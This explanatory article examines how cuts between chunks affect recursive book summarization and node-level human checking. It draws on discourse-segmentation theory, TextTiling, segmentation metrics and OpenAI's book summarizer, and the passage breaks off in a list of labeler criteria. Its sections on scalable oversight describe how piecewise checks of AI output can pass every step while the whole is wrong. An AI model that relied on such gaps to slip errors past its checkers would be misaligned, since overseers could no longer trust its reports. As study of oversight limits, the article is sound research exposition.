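# How Chunk Boundaries Affect Recursive Summarization and the People Who Check It

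## How recursive summarization works and what a cut can break

Recursive summarization condenses a text that is too long to summarize in one go. A program cuts the text into consecutive pieces, called chunks. A language model summarizes each chunk, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and repeats this until a single summary remains. The method interests people who study how to supervise AI, because a person can check each small step without reading the whole text.

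A language model can take in only so much text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, the units in which models read text. An English token is about three quarters of a word. The book summarizer OpenAI built for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used models that could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, while the books used in training averaged over 100,000 words. Context windows are now much larger, but a text that fits may still be too long for a model to handle well. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 by giving them a long list of paired keys and values and asking for the value that belonged to one key. For most of the models, accuracy dropped quickly once the list passed some tens of thousands of tokens, even though several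 of them accept 128,000.

Human reading speed sets the other limit. The labelers Wu and colleagues hired took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it, which is over fifty times as long as they spent on one small summarizing task.

### Cutting, summarizing and merging

A novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens long. At 2,048 tokens per chunk, the example size in *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a test for book summaries, it splits into 66 chunks. The point where the text is cut is called a boundary. The simplest program cuts every 2,048 tokens, wherever that falls in the story. In *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book-length summaries, Chang, Goyal and colleagues ended each chunk with a complete sentence. More elaborate programs look for the end of a scene or a topic.

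The model now summarizes each chunk separately. If each summary is 200 tokens long, ten fit into one merging step, so 66 summaries become seven and the seven become one. The whole job is a tree of 74 summarizing tasks. The 66 tasks that work on original text are the leaves, and every task in the tree is a node. This procedure is called hierarchical merging. Programmers also call it "map-reduce", and *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate "collapse" step that repeats while the combined partial results are too long for the window.

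A merging step can use only what the lower summaries contain, so its result depends heavily on what each leaf passes up. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. The right answer may be lost before merging begins if each chunk passes up only its own second-smallest number, but it always survives if each chunk passes up its two smallest. For question answering, Zhou and colleagues had each chunk pass up the relevant facts, the reasoning, a provisional answer and a confidence score on a common scale. Removing this format and the common scale lowered the average score on English-language tasks by 15.3 points, to 25.9. Someone looking for a number or the answer to a known question can work out beforehand what each chunk must pass up, but nobody can do this for a novel, because what matters in chapter 2 may depend on chapter 30.

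The main alternative is a running summary, which Chang and colleagues call incremental updating. The model summarizes the first chunk, then uses the second chunk to revise the summary, and repeats this to the end of the book, compressing the summary whenever it exceeds a set length. Chang and colleagues tried this because hierarchical merging summarizes later chunks without context from earlier ones, which they expected to do most damage in stories with several viewpoints or a nonlinear timeline. A running summary supplies that context in compressed form. It cannot supply later context, and it processes early material many more times. In the example, a fact from the first chunk has to be preserved through 65 updates, compared with two merges in the tree.

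### Checking the parts in place of the whole

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI work that is too long or too specialized for people to judge reliably by looking at it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a case close to summarization, in which an AI mediator condenses the opinions of 1,000 citizens into one group statement. It is hard for a person to check whether the model invented some of those opinions.

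One response is task decomposition, in which someone splits the task into subtasks whose answers would help a person do or judge the original, then splits those again until each piece is small enough for a person to handle. Wu and colleagues give the example of a report on climate change interventions, which breaks down into questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. Summarizing a long text suits this approach unusually well because a program can do the splitting and every piece is the same kind of task.

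A person can then check the result in two ways. In a node-level check, the checker compares a summary only with the input to that step, which is either a chunk of text or a few lower-level summaries. OpenAI's labelers worked this way. In a whole-text check, the checker compares a summary with the complete source. The node-level check exists to save the 12 hours of reading.

Both the summarizing and the node-level checking rely on the assumption that separate parts of the task can be completed independently, which Wu and colleagues state as a limitation. *Factored Cognition*, from Ought, a research organization that did much of the early work on this idea, describes it as breaking thought into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The word "mostly" matters because the tasks can still depend on one another. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), writing from the UK's AI Security Institute,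 argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that existing oversight schemes assume one person can judge each subtask correctly and that combining the judgments is straightforward. They imagine ten research papers that each support the safety of an AI system. If the papers share an untested assumption, all ten could be sound on their own terms and still justify far less confidence than ten independent results. A tree of summaries can fail in much the same way, without any faulty step for a checker to find.

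### What a cut can separate

A cross-chunk dependency exists where a passage in one chunk can be understood, or given its proper weight, only with text from another. The common kinds are these:

- **A pronoun or name whose referent lies earlier.** A chunk opens with "She signed it", and the woman and the document appear only in the chunk before.
- **A condition or exception to an earlier statement.** Clause 4 lets staff work from home, and clause 19 excludes trainees.
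- **A cause and its effect.** A flood ruins the harvest in one chunk, and the family sells the farm in another.
- **A change of time or viewpoint.** The words "ten years earlier" end one chunk, so the flashback in the next looks like the present.
- **A detail whose importance appears only later.** A guest resets a clock in the first chapter of a mystery, and the solution turns on it.
- **A theme spread thinly over the whole.** Forty small slights build up a resentment that no single chapter mentions.

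Wu and colleagues raised the mystery and the slow resentment as difficulties for their own method. They thought a program that learned where to split the text might help somewhat, but doubted it would help with the resentment, where each detail is too minor to include in any chapter summary.

Exceptions resemble contradictions. Zhou and colleagues distinguish chunks that depend on each other from chunks that conflict, and a permission in one chunk with a prohibition in another could be either. Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026), whose paper *ContraVis* presents a system for finding contradictions in contracts, say that a reviewer has to read the two provisions together to tell a conflict from an exception.

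### One contract, two cuts

Suppose that a farm and a cycling club sign the following contract.

1. The farm permits the cycling club to ride across the lower field.
2. Riders must close every gate behind them.
3. The club will repair any fence that its members damage.
4. Ride leaders will carry a copy of this permission.
5. It lapses on 30 September.
6. The club will pay the farm $200 before the first ride.
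7. The farm will keep the track clear of machinery at weekends.
8. Each side will name one person to deal with complaints.

A model summarizes the contract in two chunks, with a limit of 25 words per summary. The table shows plausible results when the cut falls between the permission and its end date, and when it falls one sentence later.

| | Cut after sentence 4 | Cut after sentence 5 |
|---|---|---|
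| Leaf summary, chunk 1 | The farm permits the cycling club to ride across the lower field. Riders must close gates, and the club repairs damaged fences. | Until 30 September the farm permits the cycling club to ride across the lower field. Riders must close gates, and the club repairs damaged fences. |
| Leaf summary, chunk 2 | The club pays the farm $200 before the first ride. The farm keeps the track clear at weekends. Each side names a complaints contact. | The same |
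| Merged summary | For $200 the cycling club may ride across the farm's lower field. Riders must close gates, and the club repairs damaged fences. | For $200 the cycling club may ride across the farm's lower field until 30 September. Riders must close gates, and the club repairs damaged fences. |
| Node-level check | All three summaries pass | All three summaries pass |
| Whole-text check | Fails: the permission appears to have no end | Passes |

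When the cut falls after sentence 4, the second chunk begins "It lapses on 30 September", and nothing in that chunk explains what lapses. To keep its summary short, the model includes the payment and drops that sentence. A node-level checker who sees only sentences 5 to 8 has little reason to object. The checker of the merging step sees two leaf summaries without a date and finds that the merged summary agrees with both. Only someone with the whole contract can tell that a member who rides in October will be trespassing.

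The cut makes this error likely but not certain. If the second leaf summary had kept the stray line, the merging step might have correctly linked the date to the permission, or it might have attached the date to the $200. A running summary would probably have avoided the error, since the model would have had the permission in its context when it processed sentence 5.

An experiment with human judges suggests that such failures occur in practice. Ought (2020) had experts read whole film reviews by Roger Ebert and build small trees of argument for true and false claims about them, with quotations as evidence. Other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then saw only one step of an argument. At the threshold for accepting a step that Ought used to study the errors, 9 of the 25 false claims were accepted, and in eight of those nine the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false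 claim held that a film was about high-school activists. Quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it, although the full review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. The counts depend heavily on the threshold. At a stricter one, only one false claim was accepted, but more than half of the true ones were rejected. The judges were assessing arguments rather than summaries, but what they could see was restricted in the same way.

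### Placement effect and partition effect

In the cycling contract, moving one cut by a sentence avoided the harm without changing the number of cuts. The placement effect is harm that can be avoided this way. A sixty-page contract might instead grant the permission on page 2 and end it on page 50. If a chunk holds four pages, every possible set of cuts separates the two passages. The partition effect is the harm that remains wherever the cuts go, because the related passages are too far apart to share a chunk.

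The two add up. Let H(c) stand for the harm from separated passages when a given number of cuts falls at positions c, and let H* be the least harm that any arrangement of that many cuts could achieve, with every chunk still short enough for the model. Then

H(c) = [H(c) − H*] + H*,

where the bracket is the placement effect and H* is the partition effect. A discourse unit is a stretch of text that belongs together by topic, scene or argument. Cutting at the edges of discourse units can shrink the bracket, because it keeps neighboring sentences that need each other in one chunk. It cannot bring page 50 any closer to page 2.

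The distance between linked passages determines which effect dominates. If chunks are C tokens long and the cuts ignore content, a link spanning d tokens is cut with probability d/C, or always once d reaches C. In *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, Bourgois and Poibeau (2025) measured these distances in three complete French novels by marking every mention of a character. They found 95% of pronouns within seven mentions of the previous reference to the same character. For names and noun phrases, the corresponding distance was 270 mentions, and the most distant 1% were more than 1,700 mentions away. The novels contain a mention roughly every seven tokens, so these distances are about 50, 1,950 and 12,300 tokens. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, cuts would separate a pronoun from a referent 50 tokens back about 2% of the time, break a link of 1,950 tokens about 95% of the time, and always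 break the longest links. Broken pronouns are therefore mostly a placement effect and fairly rare. Breaks in long links are a partition effect, but some do little harm, because a repeated name still identifies the character, though a phrase like "the widow" may not.

In contracts, too, the answer to one question can depend on several passages. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, tested each of 607 non-disclosure agreements against the same 17 statements, such as that some obligations survive the end of the agreement. Where a contract confirmed or contradicted a statement, the evidence was usually one or two sentences or list items, but sometimes as many as nine, and these were not necessarily adjacent. They also found that exceptions that negate a rule were part of what made the task hard for their models. These agreements average only about 2,250 tokens, so a single well-placed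 cut could leave many of the links between passages intact. Longer contracts need more cuts, which makes it harder to avoid breaking those links.

Xu and colleagues offer a way to separate the harm of cutting from other errors. They write the share of the ideal score that a chunking system retains as a product, ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model. Here ρ_task is the share that the best possible merger could retain from perfect chunk outputs, ρ_agg reflects the further loss from the actual merger, and ρ_model reflects the loss from mistakes within chunks. If each factor were 0.9, the system would retain 73% of the ideal score. Placement and partition effects both fall under ρ_task, because the framework takes the cuts as given. One of their tasks asks for the hidden name of a speaker in a long script. The clues are spread throughout the text, and splitting hurt performance whatever the chunk size. They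 also let neighboring chunks share 1,000 tokens, which should preserve any link shorter than that. With the one model they tried, the benefit was mixed and mostly marginal. That would make sense if most of the harm came from breaking longer links, though a single model is weak evidence.

A language model can miss connections between distant passages even when the text isn't split. Sante and colleagues planted five contradictions in each of four contracts and gave a model the plain contract text, apparently in one piece. The model found three of the five in each of the 15- and 31-page contracts, but only one of the five in each of the 47- and 55-page contracts. When their system placed related paragraphs side by side, the same model found three or four in every contract but also raised more false alarms. The test was small, with only twenty planted contradictions, but it suggests that a summary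 that omits a distant exception might have omitted it without chunking too. Checking whether chunking caused the omission requires running the model on the uncut text.

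## Finding the natural breaks in a text

A program can avoid the placement effect only if texts have natural breaks and the program can find them. Two theories from the 1980s explain where these breaks come from, and both start from the author's purpose in each passage.

### Segments, purposes and trees

*Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) divides a text or conversation into segments, each with one purpose that the author wants the audience to recognize. One purpose dominates another when the second contributes to the first. The theory also tracks what is in the audience's mind at each point. When a new segment begins, attention shifts to the people and things in it. When it ends, attention returns to those in the larger segment it contributed to. This is why "the red ball" can mean one ball during a digression and a different ball after it.

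One of their examples is an essay on the cinema from a rhetoric textbook. The writer argues that parents and teachers should keep the young from seeing too many films, but states this directly only in the last of the 16 clauses. The writer concedes in clauses 5 and 6 that films can bring great educational and ethical gains, and begins the reply in clause 7 with "But". A chunk that ended after clause 6 would stop at the edge of a segment, yet the model would read only concern about films followed by praise for them.

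*Rhetorical Structure Theory* (Mann and Thompson, 1988) divides a text into smaller units, called elementary discourse units, which are usually clauses or phrases. An analyst links neighboring units by a named relation, such as Evidence or Condition, then links the resulting spans to each other until one tree covers the whole text. In most relations, one span, the nucleus, is more essential to the author's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports it. For example, a claim is a nucleus and the evidence for it is a satellite. A few relations, such as Contrast, join spans of equal importance.

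The RST site's *Introduction to RST* parses the title and abstract of a magazine article in this way:

| Unit | Text | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Darwin as a Geologist" | Nucleus |
| 2 | "He tends to be viewed now as a biologist," | Satellite of 1 (Concession) |
| 3 | "but in his five years on the Beagle his main work was geology," | Satellite of 1 and 2 (Evidence) |
| 4 | "and he saw himself as a geologist." | Satellite of 1 and 2 (Evidence) |
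| 5 | "His work contributed significantly to the field." | Satellite of 1 and 2 (Evidence) |

Unit 5 supports the claim at the top, so its link reaches back over units 3 and 4. No sentence states that Darwin's contribution to geology is evidence that he worked as a geologist; readers infer this from the arrangement. An accurate summary of unit 5 alone could still lose that inference.

Moser and Moore (1996) argue in *Toward a Synthesis of Two Accounts of Discourse Structure* that Rhetorical Structure Theory and Grosz and Sidner's theory of discourse largely agree, because the nucleus and satellite in the first correspond to the dominating and dominated purposes in the second. Both theories also rely on a reader's judgment. An analyst who draws a rhetorical tree claims only that its relations are plausible, and one text can have several trees.

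### Finding breaks from vocabulary

A program can count words more easily than it can work out a passage's purpose. In *TextTiling*, Hearst (1997) assumed that a new subtopic brings new vocabulary. In a science article about life in space, for example, words like "continent" and "shoreline" cluster in a passage about the moon, and then "binary" and "star" replace them. TextTiling searches for such changes in five steps.

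1. **Prepare the words.** The program drops 898 very common words, including pronouns, and reduces the rest to their roots. It divides the text into strips of 20 words.
2. **Compare the two sides of each gap.** At every gap between strips, it compares the ten strips before with the ten strips after. If word t occurs a(t) times before the gap and b(t) times after it, the similarity is Σ a(t)b(t) / √(Σ a(t)² × Σ b(t)²). The result lies between 0 and 1.
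3. **Smooth the results.** It averages each similarity with those of the neighboring gaps, which removes small dips.
4. **Measure the depth of each valley.** From each gap it moves left until the similarity stops rising, does the same to the right, and adds up the two climbs.
5. **Choose the boundaries.** It keeps the gaps whose depth exceeds a cutoff and moves each boundary to the nearest paragraph break.

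For step 2, suppose "moon" occurs three times and "shoreline" once before a gap, while "moon" occurs once and "star" three times after it. The only shared word, "moon", contributes 3 × 1 = 3, and the divisor is √(10 × 10) = 10, so the similarity is 0.3.

For step 4, suppose three neighboring gaps have similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, and the outer two are peaks. The depth at the middle gap is (0.6 − 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.7. With peaks of only 0.25 and 0.22, the depth would be 0.07, even though the similarity at the middle gap would still be 0.2. The program therefore responds to a change in vocabulary relative to the surrounding text.

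The cutoff in step 5 depends on the text as well. Hearst set it at the average depth minus one standard deviation, or minus half a standard deviation to get fewer boundaries. With an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the program would keep gaps deeper than 0.2, or deeper than 0.3 with the stricter cutoff. A summarizer that needs only a few cuts could take the deepest gaps.

Hearst meant the method for text that explains or teaches, and one of her test articles shows why stories are harder. It was a chatty piece about office politics, made up of anecdotes about different people. Quoted speech caused errors because people in the anecdotes used different words from the writer. The best clue to a new anecdote was often a switch between "he" and "she", but the program had discarded those pronouns in its first step. Novels are likely to cause the same problems because they are full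 of dialogue and pronouns.

### How far readers agree

To test the program, Hearst asked seven readers to mark the paragraph breaks where the topic changed in each of 12 magazine articles, most of them 1,800 to 2,500 words long. The readers marked 39.1% of the paragraph breaks on average. Hearst counted a paragraph break as a real topic change if at least three of the seven readers had marked it, then measured how well each reader's marks matched these breaks.

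Hearst measured agreement with kappa, which is (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.647, with E at 0.524, which implies that readers matched the verdict at about 83% of paragraph breaks. By a convention she cites, 0.8 is good and 0.67 is the minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. The comparison also favored agreement, because each reader's own marks had helped form the verdict.

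TextTiling did better than chance but worse than people when measured against the same verdicts. At its more liberal cutoff, 66% of the boundaries it chose were real (precision), and it found 75% of the real ones (recall). The readers averaged 83% precision and 71% recall, and random placement scored about 50% on both.

A break that most readers agree on can still be a bad place to cut. In the article about life in space, five of the seven readers marked a break before a paragraph that opens with "For the last two centuries". Hearst points out that this paragraph, although it sounds like a fresh start, answers a question posed at the end of the previous one. A program that imitated these readers perfectly would separate the question from its answer.

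Passonneau and Litman (1997), in *Discourse Segmentation by Human and Automated Means*, instead studied 20 spoken retellings of a short film about a man picking pears. Seven untrained people divided each transcript according to what the speaker was trying to do. They could place a boundary between any two short spoken phrases. On average, they marked 16.1% of the possible places, but individual rates ranged from 5.5% to 41.3%.

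Annotators agreed with the majority 89% of the time overall but only 73% of the time on boundaries, because most of the overall agreement came from places where almost nobody saw a break. Individual annotators were unreliable. When Passonneau and Litman paired people who had marked similar numbers of boundaries, agreement averaged only 0.34 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and ranged from −0.3 to 0.9. Agreement was higher, at 0.58, on the four stories with enough annotators to form two groups of four, where they compared the boundaries that at least three members of each group had marked.

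A summarizer doesn't need to find every boundary, so disagreement about the weaker ones matters much less. Out of every 100 possible places, four or five were marked by six or seven people, and about 48 by nobody. The spoken phrases averaged just under seven words, so a nearly unanimous break came roughly every 150 words, or 200 tokens. If written stories resemble these retellings, a chunk of 2,048 tokens contains about ten such breaks, and the summarizer has to find only one of them near the length limit.

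### Scoring a program that cuts text

Precision and recall are poor measures of how well a program segments text because they give no credit for near misses. A boundary placed one sentence off counts as both a false boundary and a missed one. Near misses are also common among human annotators, and *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) attributes them to the difficulty of the task rather than to mistakes.

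Two other measures slide a window of k sentences along the text, with k usually set to half the average segment length. The first, Pk, considers the two sentences at the ends of the window. It is the share of positions at which the program and the reference disagree about whether those sentences belong to the same segment. Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, showed that Pk punishes missed boundaries more than false ones and is still too hard on near misses. Their replacement, WindowDiff, counts the boundaries inside the window and records an error whenever the program's count differs from the reference. *Problem-Oriented Segmentation and Retrieval* (2024), a study of tutoring conversations, writes it as

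WindowDiff = (number of windows where the counts differ) / (N − k)

for a text of N lines. Lower is better on both measures.

The table compares four attempts to find the breaks in an example text of 24 sentences. The true breaks come after sentences 8 and 16, so k is 4 and there are 20 windows. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and higher is better.

| Program's cuts | F1 | Pk | WindowDiff |
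|---|---|---|---|
| After 9 and 16 (near miss) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After 12 and 16 (far miss) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After 16 only (one missing) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After 8, 10 and 16 (one extra) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The near miss gets an F1 score no higher than the far one, and leaving out the boundary scores higher than both. The last row shows that Pk penalizes false boundaries lightly. At two of the affected positions, a true boundary already separates the ends of the window, so the extra one adds no penalty.

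None of these scores directly measures the damage to a summary. The bad cut in the cycling contract was a near miss, only one sentence too early, but the reader lost the end date. A cut in the middle of a long description might be far from any true boundary and do no harm. The survey *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024) calls evaluation an unsolved problem even for segmentation alone, because researchers have not settled how to weigh missing, extra and misplaced boundaries against each other.

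### Segmenters that learn from headings

Later programs learned from examples instead of counting repeated words. The examples usually come from texts that their authors have already divided with headings. *Document Summarization with Text Segmentation* (2023) used the sections of scientific articles. A program trained on them had a Pk error score of 0.183, compared with 0.403 for one that used no training examples.

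The largest common test of this kind is WIKI-727K, about 727,000 Wikipedia articles with their section headings as the true boundaries. In *Toward General Semantic Chunking* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues at the software company KingSoft trained a small language model on it. The model can read about 13,000 tokens at once and estimates the probability of a topic change after each sentence. It found 73% of the section breaks, but only 46% of the boundaries it proposed were section breaks. Its average F1 was 0.55, compared with 0.52 for the best of three other small models, which wrote out their segments as text. The comparison included no large models, so it doesn't establish the best score current AI can reach.

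That score also understates how useful the program might be. F1 gives no credit for near misses, and some of the "false" boundaries may be real changes of topic that a Wikipedia editor didn't mark with a heading. The probabilities also let a program choose among possible cuts. The KingSoft team first cuts wherever the probability passes a threshold. If a chunk is still too long, for example over 700 tokens, the program cuts it again at the most probable break inside it. If a chunk is very short, for example under 85 tokens, the program joins it to the neighbor across the less probable boundary. A summarizer could use the same procedure with a higher length limit.

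Headings are a convenient source of training data, but texts that already have them need a segmenter least. *SegNSP* (2026) tests its method on Wikipedia sections and on a harder collection organized by agenda items, where procedural language and lists often hide changes of topic. *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings* (2026) uses no labeled examples. It represents each sentence as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then looks for points where the pattern of those numbers shifts. This is close to Hearst's idea but uses meanings instead of word counts, so it might work better when a writer avoids repeating words.

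Fiction needs different cues. The linguist Wallace Chafe, who collected the pear stories, described an episode boundary as a point where place, time, characters and events all change together, though often only some of them do. Listeners seem to notice such points. In one retelling, at least five of the seven annotators agreed on six boundaries, and the seven resulting segments closely matched the film's seven episodes. Passonneau and Litman also found that programs came closer to human performance when they combined pauses, phrases such as "well anyway", and the way speakers referred to people and things. A novel has no audible pauses, but it has chapter headings and sometimes blank lines between scenes.

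Chapter headings alone don't supply most of the breaks a program needs. If a novel of 100,000 words has 30 equal chapters, each is about 4,400 tokens long and needs at least three chunks of up to 2,048 tokens. The headings then supply 29 of the 89 cuts, and the program must find the other 60 within chapters. Cutting at every heading also raises the number of chunks from 66 to 90, because many chunks end before they are full.

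### Links that cross every set of cuts

Better segmentation cannot avoid every break in a text's structure. A rhetorical tree connects all the units of a text, so at least one relation crosses every gap, and dividing the text into m chunks breaks at least m − 1 relations. In the Darwin passage, a cut after unit 4 separates one piece of evidence from the claim, a cut after unit 3 separates two, and a cut after unit 2 separates all three. A good segmenter can choose the least damaging cut, but no cut is harmless if every relation matters.

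Related parts of a text can be far apart even though the RST site describes related spans as "virtually always adjacent", because spans grow longer toward the top of the tree. If chapter 1 of a book makes a claim and chapters 2 to 9 give the evidence, the two spans are adjacent, but the last piece of evidence is eight chapters from the claim. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, criticize fixed-length chunks for disrupting a document's structure. To help a program check summaries, they cut along the upper levels of a parsed tree instead. Their chunks are still consecutive stretches of text, so some relations must cross from one chunk to another.

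One of the pear stories shows how cutting at a natural break can separate a pronoun from the person it refers to. The speaker describes three boys helping a boy who has fallen off his bicycle, digresses about a paddle and ball that one of the three is carrying, and then returns to the boy with the bicycle by saying "he's on his way again". Most of the annotators marked a break on each side of the digression. If a program cuts at both breaks, the last chunk contains "he" but nobody it could refer to. If it cuts only at the first, the nearest candidate is the boy with the paddle, and the summary may identify the wrong boy as the one leaving.

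Grosz and Sidner's theory allows for such returns, because two stretches of text can belong to the same segment even when other text separates them. The three parts in the pear story come to only about 20 phrases, so a single chunk could hold them all. If a digression were as long as a chapter, the harm would be a partition effect.

Even a complete rhetorical tree would leave out some links. Passonneau and Litman note that researchers have often questioned whether discourse forms a tree at all. In the mystery where a guest resets a clock, a tree might attach the clock to the description of the party as a background detail. It would then leave out the clock's connection to the solution thirty chapters later, because that link runs across branches. Counting the relations broken in the tree therefore gives only a minimum for the number of links the cuts separate.

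## OpenAI's book summarizer and its labelers

The first large test of recursive summarization as a way to supervise AI used novels, where links between distant passages are especially common. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), presents the project as part of the company's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Wu and colleagues chose narrative fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of book to summarize. They trained two sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The larger had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

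### From 200 passages to one summary

The program cut each book into leaves of about 600 tokens, or 450 words, and the model summarized each leaf in at most 128 tokens. The model then merged these summaries, 10 to 13 at a time, into summaries of at most 192 tokens. Above that level, it merged two to eight summaries at a time, with a limit of 384 tokens. An average book had about 200 leaves, 20 first-level merges, two or three merges above those, and a final merge, for a total of roughly 225 tasks.

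OpenAI published an example of the process for *Romeo and Juliet*. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a newsletter item, gives the number of words at each level:

| Level | Pieces | Total words | Average words per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original play | 72 | 25,433 | 353 |
| Leaf summaries | 72 | 5,809 | 81 |
| Merged summaries | 7 | 692 | 99 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 | 116 |

The final summary has fewer than two words for each of the 72 sections, so it has to omit most details however well the program divides the text.

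The program tried to cut each book into pieces of similar length, preferably at white space, such as several blank lines in a row or the end of a chapter. Wu and colleagues note that it relied on rules of thumb, with no guarantee that they would work. It did not look for changes of topic, place or characters. Since an average book needed about 199 cuts, most must have fallen inside chapters.

The leaves were much shorter than the model's window of 2,048 tokens because the window also had to hold the new summary and some context. For context, the program supplied as many summaries of earlier passages from the same level of the tree as would fit. With a leaf of 600 tokens and a summary of 128, there were 1,320 tokens left, enough for about ten earlier summaries of full length. When the model summarized leaf 150, it would have had summaries of roughly leaves 140 to 149, which cover 5% of the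 book. Anything from the first 139 leaves was missing unless one of those ten summaries mentioned it.

The researchers found early on that this context helped the model predict human-written summaries. Supplying the earlier text in its original wording worked less well. They attribute this to the window being too short for the model to benefit from the extra information. The same 1,320 tokens would hold only about two leaves of original text.

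Earlier original text and summaries of it help resolve different references. If a leaf begins with "She refused", the sentence before the cut probably shows who refused, while a summary might leave that person out. If a leaf mentions a cousin who first appeared 3,000 words earlier, ten summaries are more likely to identify the cousin than two leaves of original text. Supplying summaries therefore helped more with distant references than with the nearby ones that a badly placed cut breaks.

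### Moving the cuts

The cutting program also used a random seed, a number that determines its random choices. A different seed gave a different set of cuts under the same rules.

Wu and colleagues generated three summaries of each book from each model so that they could average out chance differences. Language models usually vary their output by choosing each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most probable next word, so the same input should produce the same summary. To get different summaries at that setting, the researchers changed the seed, which moved the cuts between chunks. They found that this produced "significant variation in the summaries".

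Since only the cuts had changed, their position must have affected the result. But the researchers did not measure the variation or sort it by cause. They report no statistical test, so "significant" appears to mean noticeable here.

Placement effects could account for some of it. One seed might put a cut between a speech and the speaker's name, and the model might then credit the speech to someone else. Moving a cut can also change a summary without separating related text. A leaf summary may include a quarrel if the rest of the leaf describes the weather, but omit it if the leaf also contains a murder. Small differences can spread because each leaf summary becomes context for about the next ten leaves. Two summaries of the same book could end up quite different but equally good.

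To isolate the effect of where the cuts fall, readers would need to rate summaries from many seeds and trace the errors back to particular cuts. It would also help to measure how much the summaries vary when the cuts stay fixed and something unimportant changes, such as the wording of the instruction. If they varied just as much, the variation from moving the cuts would be weak evidence that bad cuts do harm.

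### The dance that became a marriage proposal

Wu and colleagues describe one error that they blame on missing context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but according to the researchers, the leaf alone did not. The model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

They do not identify the passage, but at least two scenes in Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* fit. At the ball in chapter 18, Darcy surprises Elizabeth with "his application for her hand", and "without knowing what she did, she accepted him". The same sentence begins "When those dances were over", about 35 words before "hand", and Austen mentions dancing again about 70 words after it. In chapter 6, Darcy requests "the honour of her hand" at a party, and Austen mentions dancing about 30 words before the request and again about 30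 words after it.

These distances are much shorter than a leaf, which is about 450 words. In chapter 18, the mentions of dancing before and after the request are about 110 words apart, so any leaf of normal length that includes the request also includes at least one of them. The same is true in chapter 6.

If the error came from either scene, the model therefore probably misread a passage that contained the clue, and placement was probably not the cause.

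Wider context might still have prevented the mistake. Someone who has read the first 17 chapters knows that Elizabeth dislikes Darcy and would be unlikely to agree to marry him at a ball. That knowledge comes from many scenes, which could not all fit in a 450-word leaf, though the summaries of earlier leaves may have supplied some of it. To the extent that the error came from lacking this knowledge, it was a partition effect.

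The model's existing knowledge may also have misled it. Darcy does propose to Elizabeth later in the novel, and GPT-3's original training data very probably included such a famous book. Wu and colleagues report that their models drew on such knowledge. In summarizing a prequel to the *Hunger Games* books, a model mentioned characters who appear only in the main trilogy. When the researchers renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort.

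To narrow down the cause, someone could run the same model on the scene with the cuts in several places, and then on a longer stretch of the chapter in one piece. If the marriage proposal appeared in every summary, the cuts would not be the cause.

### Clues and feelings spread across a book

The other two difficulties that Wu and colleagues describe, the mystery clue and the slowly growing resentment, are possible cases rather than observed errors. Both would result mainly from how the text is divided into chunks.

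A clue and the scene that explains it may be 80,000 words apart, far more than the model's window could hold. Earlier summaries don't help the model recognize the clue, because the explanation comes later in the book. By the time the model reaches the explanation, any summary that mentioned the clue is no longer in its context. The model can connect the two only when it merges summaries, and only if it kept a detail that seemed pointless in every summary up to that point.

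Resentment that builds through forty small slights is even harder. Moving the cuts might bring two or three slights into one leaf, but the pattern depends on most of them. A model that read the whole book at once might also miss the pattern, so the cuts may not cause all of the harm.

Learned splitting, which the researchers suggested as a partial remedy, could let a model return to earlier passages as well as choose better places to cut. In the general procedure they sketch, a model requests one subtask at a time and can use the answer to decide what to request next. After reaching the end of a mystery, it could request a subtask to find out who had touched the clock in chapter 1. This would reduce the partition effect even if the cuts stayed in the same places. For their book summarizer, however, the researchers used the fixed rule.

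In a related test, Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and added each question to every step of the tree, so that each leaf summary could include anything relevant to it. They judged that the final outputs contained a correct answer to 29 questions and a partial or inferable answer to another 8, compared with 10 and 12 for ordinary summaries.

Correct answers survived almost three times as often when the model knew the question from the start. Part of the gain probably came from the model being able to devote its whole output to one question. Many of the texts also appeared to be the wrong books for their questions, which lowered both scores. Even so, the result suggests that much of the information lost in a tree of summaries is lost because the model cannot tell that anyone will need it, and better chunk boundaries wouldn't solve that problem.

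### What the labelers judged

To train the model, labelers first wrote summaries for it to imitate. Later they compared pairs of the model's summaries and chose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the summarizer was trained to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

The instructions to labelers set out four criteria:

- **Coverage.** The summary should contain the important information and leave out minor details.
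- **Accuracy.** Everything in the summary should be true to the original passage.
- **Coherence.** The summary should make sense to someone who ignores the passage.
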